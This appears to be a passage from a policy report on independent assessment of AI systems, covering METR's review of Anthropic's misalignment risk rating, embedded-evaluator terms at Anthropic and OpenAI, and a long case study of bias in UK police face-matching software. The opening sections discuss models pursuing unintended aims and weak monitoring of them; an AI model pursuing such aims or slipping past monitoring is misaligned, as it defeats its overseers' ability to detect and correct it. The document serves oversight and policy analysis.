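Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. In its 186-page report from August 2026, the company raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The company also changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological misuse after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its filters.

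In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

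So METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but didn't accept that the report had established it. The agreement may also not last long. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, Anthropic has to establish the conclusion again for each more capable model. At some point it would have to rely on its safeguards and alignment training, and METR didn't base its agreement on either.

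The review also shows why access matters. METR read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, METR had only the internal report, so it could judge the argument but couldn't check whether Anthropic had left anything out of that version too.

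Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions when Anthropic read the review before publication. A veto is a problem even when a company doesn't use it, because outsiders may never hear of blocked reviews, and the published ones may be milder. This review was harsh, which is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't using its veto to suppress criticism.

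METR had more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access changed METR's view.

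These reviews have had some influence on Anthropic's reports. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. It is harder to know whether the reviews influence what Anthropic builds or releases. Apollo Research, another evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that having assessors inside a company "may not amount to much" if their findings have little effect on such decisions.

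### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge, but the terms that followed were quite different.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. The company can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

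OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and listed four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have published their terms in some detail: Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
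|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Length | Continuing | Six weeks, from early December | Four months |
| What the assessor can't publish | Sensitive material that Anthropic has redacted | Anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally | What staff say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
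| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| May the assessor explain how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes, if they did so meaningfully | Yes |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the OpenAI pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but thinks the pledge has not been met. METR's work at OpenAI is also narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own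 priorities only within that run.

The rule about internal models is the most damaging of these restrictions. Outsiders can already test released models, and the main reason to put an assessor inside the company is to learn about the models outsiders can't test. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may act on them, but if it doesn't, the public won't know there was anything to act on.

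OpenAI's restriction on quoting staff is easier to defend, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. But it also lets the company decide which remarks to confirm. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, so readers will at least learn of the gap.

Goodfire is closer to a contractor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a company that OpenAI might buy is a poor choice for an independent assessor.

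OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. GovAI's paper recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Six weeks of work can show whether an arrangement is practical, but it can't cover any models the company trains afterward.

### Voluntary or compulsory

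New York required a shallow check but hardly enforced it. Anthropic volunteered for a much deeper check by METR, but can also end it. Gyges considers this limitation decisive, because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Companies can also decline to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because those four agreed to join.

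The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, makes a similar argument about the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute tests the most capable models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on the companies' cooperation. The committee notes that this cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It lists ten gaps in British policy, including no legal powers to access models, no independent verification of safety claims and no power to stop a deployment. It wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable.

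Mandatory assessment can also go wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, surveyed the many recent proposals, which range from audits of particular uses to a government body that approves systems before release. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York's law as a duty that was apparently too narrow to change what employers do. A company might also use a mandatory certificate to defend itself when someone it has harmed complains.

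Cotra's doubts about methods add to the case for caution, because a law that prescribed today's tests for misalignment could oblige assessors to keep using them after better ones appeared. But they don't count against compulsory access, since a legislature can require developers to admit qualified assessors and let them publish, while leaving the choice of tests to the assessors. It could also prescribe tests for hiring tools, where an auditor can already compare the tool's predictions with how the people hired turned out. Illinois's audit duty, which begins in 2028, will provide early evidence of whether compulsory audits of frontier developers can work before the methods are settled.

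### Who pays the assessor

An assessor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was over it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that a sample of the readings would be rechecked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from changing how auditors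 were paid.

Public funding frees an assessor from dependence on the client but makes it dependent on ministers and budgets. A public body also has to compete for staff with companies that pay far more, which is one reason the Commons committee wants the AI Security Institute's access to talent protected.

Some evaluators do not rely on clients or the state for funding. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This is a large sum for a non-profit, but donors who worry about catastrophes are unlikely to fund checks on everyday tools, such as one a council uses for case notes.

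Most deployers will therefore have to pay for their own assessments, but they can still copy much of the Gujarat design. Several councils that use the same tool could pay into a common fund. Someone other than the managers who want the tool would choose the assessor, whose fee would be fixed in advance, and a second assessor would recheck a random sample of the grades. Before anyone knows the result, the councils should commit by contract to publishing it.

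## How the evidence worked in one case: face matching by UK police

British police search their stored photographs with face-matching software that has been through most of the checks described so far. A national laboratory tested it, police chiefs changed its threshold and then changed it back, a regulator audited its use, and inspectors looked at what investigators did with the results. The laboratory did its part well, and most of the problems lay in what police and officials did with its findings.

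### Nineteen million photographs

UK forces use the Police National Database to share intelligence. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's results, police have been able to search it by face since 2013. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month against roughly 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain.

This case concerns retrospective face matching, which starts with a picture of someone the police want to identify, usually from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. (The cameras in *Bridges* scanned a live crowd.) The software scores how closely each stored face resembles the one in the picture and returns the best matches. A trained operator compares them by eye and passes any convincing match to the investigating officer, who also reviews it. Police mainly use the method to look for suspects, but they can also use it to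 identify missing or dead people.

The main rule for users is that a match is intelligence, not evidence. It can give an officer a name to investigate, but the officer must look for other information that supports the match before acting on it.

Several organisations share responsibility for the system. The company Cognitec provides the algorithm, which the Home Office bought. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, has given orders on how to set the algorithm, and each force answers for its own officers. The people affected are mostly those in the stored photographs, any of whom could come up as a possible match for a crime they had nothing to do with.

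### How the laboratory tested the software

In winter 2023, the Home Office commissioned an independent test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. This was late, because police had been using this version of the software since 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office's own tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women and differences between racial groups.

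The test, described in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used photographs of 401 volunteers, either police cadets or people from agencies for actors and extras. The researchers searched for the volunteers' faces among about 180,000 custody images, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. In 3,513 searches, the reference images included another photograph of the volunteer. In the other 3,914, the reference images didn't include the volunteer, so any face the software returned was wrong. The officer who looked for bias in *Bridges* had no figures for searches where the person was missing from the reference images.

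The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches with a true match. It ranked the right person second in two others and could not process the image in the last. But these searches used no threshold, and without one the software returns the closest faces it can find even if the person isn't in the database.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false positives but found only 91.9 per cent of the true matches. At 0.8, it found 99.0 per cent but sometimes returned a wrong face when the person wasn't in the reference images. This happened in 0.04 per cent of such searches for White people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent. The table shows how many of every 10,000 searches without a true match would return a wrong face at these rates.

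| Person in the picture | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 0 | 20 | 270 | 3,260 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1,160 |
| Asian | 0 | 20 | 400 | 4,370 |
| Black | 0 | 60 | 550 | 5,100 |
| Black men | 0 | 0 | 40 | 2,680 |
| Black women | 0 | 120 | 990 | 7,160 |

The strictest setting may not be the best. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 loses 160 of every 10,000 true matches and avoids 250 wrong results in every 10,000 searches that have no true match. Raising it again to 0.9 loses another 550 true matches and avoids only 20 more wrong results. It also introduces a different gap between ethnic groups. At 0.9, the software finds 98 per cent of Asian people who are in the database, 91 per cent of White people and 87 per cent of Black people.

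### How big the difference between groups is

Wilding and Boffey report that the software returned false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women at certain settings. That matches the National Physical Laboratory's figures at the 0.8 setting, which are 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.1 per cent for White women. The ratio is imprecise because the 0.1 per cent probably reflects a single wrong result among roughly 800 searches. The 9.9 per cent is also uncertain, since it comes from 60 women, and the laboratory's standard error implies a range of about 4.8 to 15 per cent. Even the bottom of that range is far above the rate for White women, so the difference is real even if "100 times" isn't exact.

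The ratio is also a poor guide to how much harm a setting does. At a threshold of 0.7, the software returned a wrong face in 7,160 of every 10,000 searches for Black women, only about five times the rate for White women. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cut that number to 990 but made the ratio much worse. A police chief could improve the ratio by lowering the threshold, but this would expose more people in every group to false matches.

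A false match puts a stranger in the database at risk, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture, so who is at risk also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would come up as the wrong top match at a threshold of 0.7 if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. White men made up about 69 per cent of the arrests it used but only 29 per cent of the wrong top matches. Asian men made up 7 per cent of the arrests and 27 per cent of the wrong matches, and Black women 1 per cent and 9 per cent. The real proportions will differ because the police database, unlike the test set, doesn't hold equal numbers from each group.

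### What the test could not settle

Most of the volunteers' photographs were much better than anything from a street camera. If a picture came out blurred, the photographer usually took another. The laboratory warns that similarity scores can change with image quality, so police may need to adjust the threshold for the pictures they have. In Scotland, a review found that a "sizeable portion" of the images police collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for this kind of search, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2*.

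The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test set, so the software has many more chances to find a lookalike. If every stored image had the same independent chance of a false match, a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent with 180,000 images would rise to about 19 per cent with 19 million. This estimate is crude because the database may hold several photographs of the same person and a different mix of people than the test set has. Still, the laboratory's false positive rates are much better for comparing settings and groups than for predicting how many wrong faces officers see.

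The test did not cover officers' checking, although the police rely on it to catch wrong matches. Outsiders also cannot tell which column of the table applies, because the Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the threshold in use. However, the Home Office says the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, it found the right person in 97.4 per cent of searches at 0.85 and 99.0 per cent at 0.8, so the setting was probably about 0.8 or lower.

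The Home Office's summary reports how often the software succeeds, but gives no figure for how often it returns the wrong person (a false positive) at that setting. The summary's only information about false positives is that the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances."

### The threshold goes up and comes down again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the order was reversed the following month. NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained show that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 such searches to 3,500.

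According to the documents, the higher threshold had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". That could well be true, because a missed match may leave a rapist unidentified, whereas a wrong match does little harm if the operator rejects it. The Home Office says trained officers carefully review the results before anyone takes further action. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

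Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and said wrong matches also waste police time.

The argument depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, which the fall from 56 to 14 per cent in searches producing possible matches doesn't show. If the higher threshold was 0.9 and the software worked as well on police pictures as it did in the laboratory, it would have found about 92 per cent of the true matches. No more than about 15 searches in 100 could then have had a true match to find, so at least 41 of the 56 that produced possible matches before the change would have produced only wrong ones. But if true matches score much lower on blurred CCTV pictures, many of the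 lost leads may have been correct, and the forces' argument would have some merit.

Police could have checked whether the lost leads were useful by taking a few hundred searches that returned a face only at the lower setting and recording how many led to the right person. Without a count like that, "fewer leads" could mean either that the tool had stopped working or that it had stopped suggesting innocent people.

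The process failed at the decision about the threshold. The laboratory had supplied the error rates needed to make it properly, but the reported reason for returning to the earlier threshold was a drop in output. A sound decision would have included a record of how much worse police considered a miss than a false match, and who accepted the remaining risk to the people in the database.

### Why the officers' check does not remove the bias

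The official defence depends on human reviewers discarding false matches. The Court of Appeal had already rejected a similar defence in *Bridges*, and the studies of automation bias give reason to doubt that reviewers catch most errors.

If operators reject the same share of wrong faces for every group, fewer errors get through, but the ratio between groups stays the same. Suppose they reject 95 per cent. In 10,000 searches at 0.8, about 50 of the 990 wrong results for Black women would get past them, compared with an average of about 0.5 for White women. To narrow the ratio, operators would have to reject a larger share of wrong faces from the groups the software confuses most, but these are the faces for which it most often finds a close lookalike.

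Police could measure this by planting errors and counting how many are caught for each group. The test should also include the investigating officer, who may trust a match more because a colleague has already approved it.

### Who knew, and when

A national system that wrongly suggests suspects clearly falls within the ICO's remit, but the ICO learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about 14 months after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing" because the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The ICO asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

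Ministers had known since October 2024, according to an official answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Home Office received the laboratory's final report in April 2025, and an updated version was ready for publication that October. It came out in December, on the day the government opened a consultation on facial recognition law.

A delay of a few months is easy to defend because the findings needed checking and early results can mislead people. But the regulator was not told for more than a year, while police kept using the software, and that is much harder to defend. The ICO could have reviewed the evidence confidentially and might have questioned the reversal of the threshold before it became settled practice.

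The secrecy may also have affected other advice. By spring 2025, police chiefs and ministers knew about the bias, but the public didn't. That spring, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects the police, urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face matching. The inspectorate wanted forces to have a rule by June requiring officers to search the databases before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

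Once the Home Office decided to publish, it did so properly. The laboratory's report gives the design, the error rates for each group and the standard errors, so critics could use the government's own figures against it. The main omission is still the threshold. It is hard to see how a criminal could exploit the threshold, and without it outsiders cannot tell which of the published error rates matter.

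### What inspectors found

As part of its response to the test, the Home Office asked the inspectorate to examine how police use these searches and establish whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors published their report on 11 November 2026.

In their findings on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), UK police inspectors wrote that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some investigators also made too few other enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the findings, drawing on the Guardian's coverage.

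These findings weaken the official defence more than the laboratory's did. After the test, the Home Office said that police had reissued training and guidance to remind trained users of the manual safeguards. Almost a year later, some investigators who received search results still didn't know the most important rule. This is probably because the people who run the searches have specialist training, but the match then goes to an officer who may never have used the database. If so, reminding the operators again won't help, and the warning has to be included with each match.

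The inspection can't show how often a wrong match leads to a wrongful arrest, because "a small number of cases" isn't an error rate. There are enough searches for even rare mistakes to matter. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, gives the inspectorate's count as 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74 per cent, or about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. If one in 1,000 of those led an officer to act against the wrong person, there would be about 216 such cases a year.

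A lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak reassurance if nobody keeps good records. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said that police weren't logging these searches, and that people could therefore become suspects without knowing why. Someone whom police question and release may never learn that software suggested them as a match, and a force that doesn't log its searches can't check afterwards whether it did.

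The inspection also found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, far from the laboratory's conditions, and that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. Computer Weekly reports that Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, had already estimated in 2023 that the database probably held several million images unlawfully. Each of these images exposes someone to false matches in searches that shouldn't include them.

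Ben Russell, the NPCC's lead on facial recognition, responded that police remained committed to using it ethically and proportionately, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities". The inspectors do support the technology, but Kathryn Stone, the inspector responsible, also said that forces must be able to show that safeguards are in place and that people still make the decisions. Forces evidently can't show this for some investigators.

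### The regulator's audits

The ICO had meanwhile begun auditing individual forces. It examined retrospective matching at Leicestershire Police, which wasn't using live cameras at the time. Across the forces it visited, it found both good practice and things to improve (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). In August 2026 it set out its expectations of police in a wider report. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes the audit results as a mixed picture of compliance. The ICO urged forces to follow its recommendations (Muncaster, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, 2026).

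Essex Police did better than the national bodies had. It paused its live cameras before the ICO arrived, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a force loses less by pausing live cameras than by giving up a national search tool. But it shows that a force can treat a worrying result as a reason to stop until someone has investigated.

Oversight worked, but it came late. The inspectors found what the laboratory had left out, and the auditors visited police forces. Both published their main findings about two years after police chiefs first heard about the bias, and the inspection began only after the government asked for it.

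### A perfect score for the replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same photographs and published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches with a true match. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale, it found every true match and returned no false ones, so its accuracy did not differ between groups.

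The new software is a real improvement. In this test it avoided both false matches and missed matches, while the old software could avoid false matches only by missing about 8 per cent of the true ones.

The perfect range of thresholds needs some caution, because the researchers found it from this test's scores. It starts roughly where the last false match disappeared and ends where the software began to miss true matches. On other pictures, particularly poor ones, those two points could move closer together or cross, which would leave no threshold that avoids both errors. The Home Office should pick a threshold and then test it on fresh images, preferably from real investigations where police later confirmed who the person was.

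Sixty Black women are also too few to show that a problem has gone. Searches for the same woman aren't independent, so it is safest to count women instead of searches. Finding no false matches among 60 women is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent.

Outside the perfect range, error rates again differ between demographic groups. At a lower threshold, where 5 per cent of all searches produced false positives, the rate was 8.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8 per cent for those over 41. At a much higher threshold, the software missed more Black people than White people and more women than men. If forces again complain of too few leads and someone lowers the threshold, the laboratory's best result will no longer apply.

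The government now claims more than the evidence shows. In December 2025 the Home Office described a test result, saying the new algorithm had "no statistically significant bias". Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, makes a promise about the algorithm in use, calling it "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

The Home Office expected the new algorithm to be operational in 2026, but now says forces can roll it out from 2027. Its purpose may also widen by then. The laboratory notes that it could be used when an officer photographs someone in the street and searches for a match immediately. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* found that officials had discussed a national version of this with forces several times, although the Home Office says it has no plans for one. A false match in such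 a search would affect the person standing in front of the officer, and there would be much less time to check it, so this use would need its own test and legal review.

### The planned law

The inspectors complained that legislation hasn't kept up with the technology and that no comprehensive statute governs it. A week earlier, the government had announced that it would write one. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), a new watchdog will merge and extend the existing oversight roles. It will monitor whether forces follow the rules, and in extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The law will also require rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and police will have to follow a new code of practice.

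William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but says it lacks detail in important areas. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks what will go into the law and what into the code, who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. He expects the answers in the Police Reform Bill.

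A duty to test wouldn't have prevented the failures in this case, because police already had a good test when they reversed the threshold. The bill would do more if it required police to publish the threshold with its error rates, to record who approved it and why, and to tell the watchdog promptly when a test finds bias. When the laboratory's results came out in December 2025, Webster made a similar point, asking the Home Office to consider how regulators would learn of such risks in good time.

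The watchdog's powers would also have to cover the national bodies that make decisions for all forces. The announcement describes injunctions against individual forces, but the NPCC ordered the higher threshold for all of them, on software that the Home Office had bought. An injunction against Leicestershire Police would not change the national setting.
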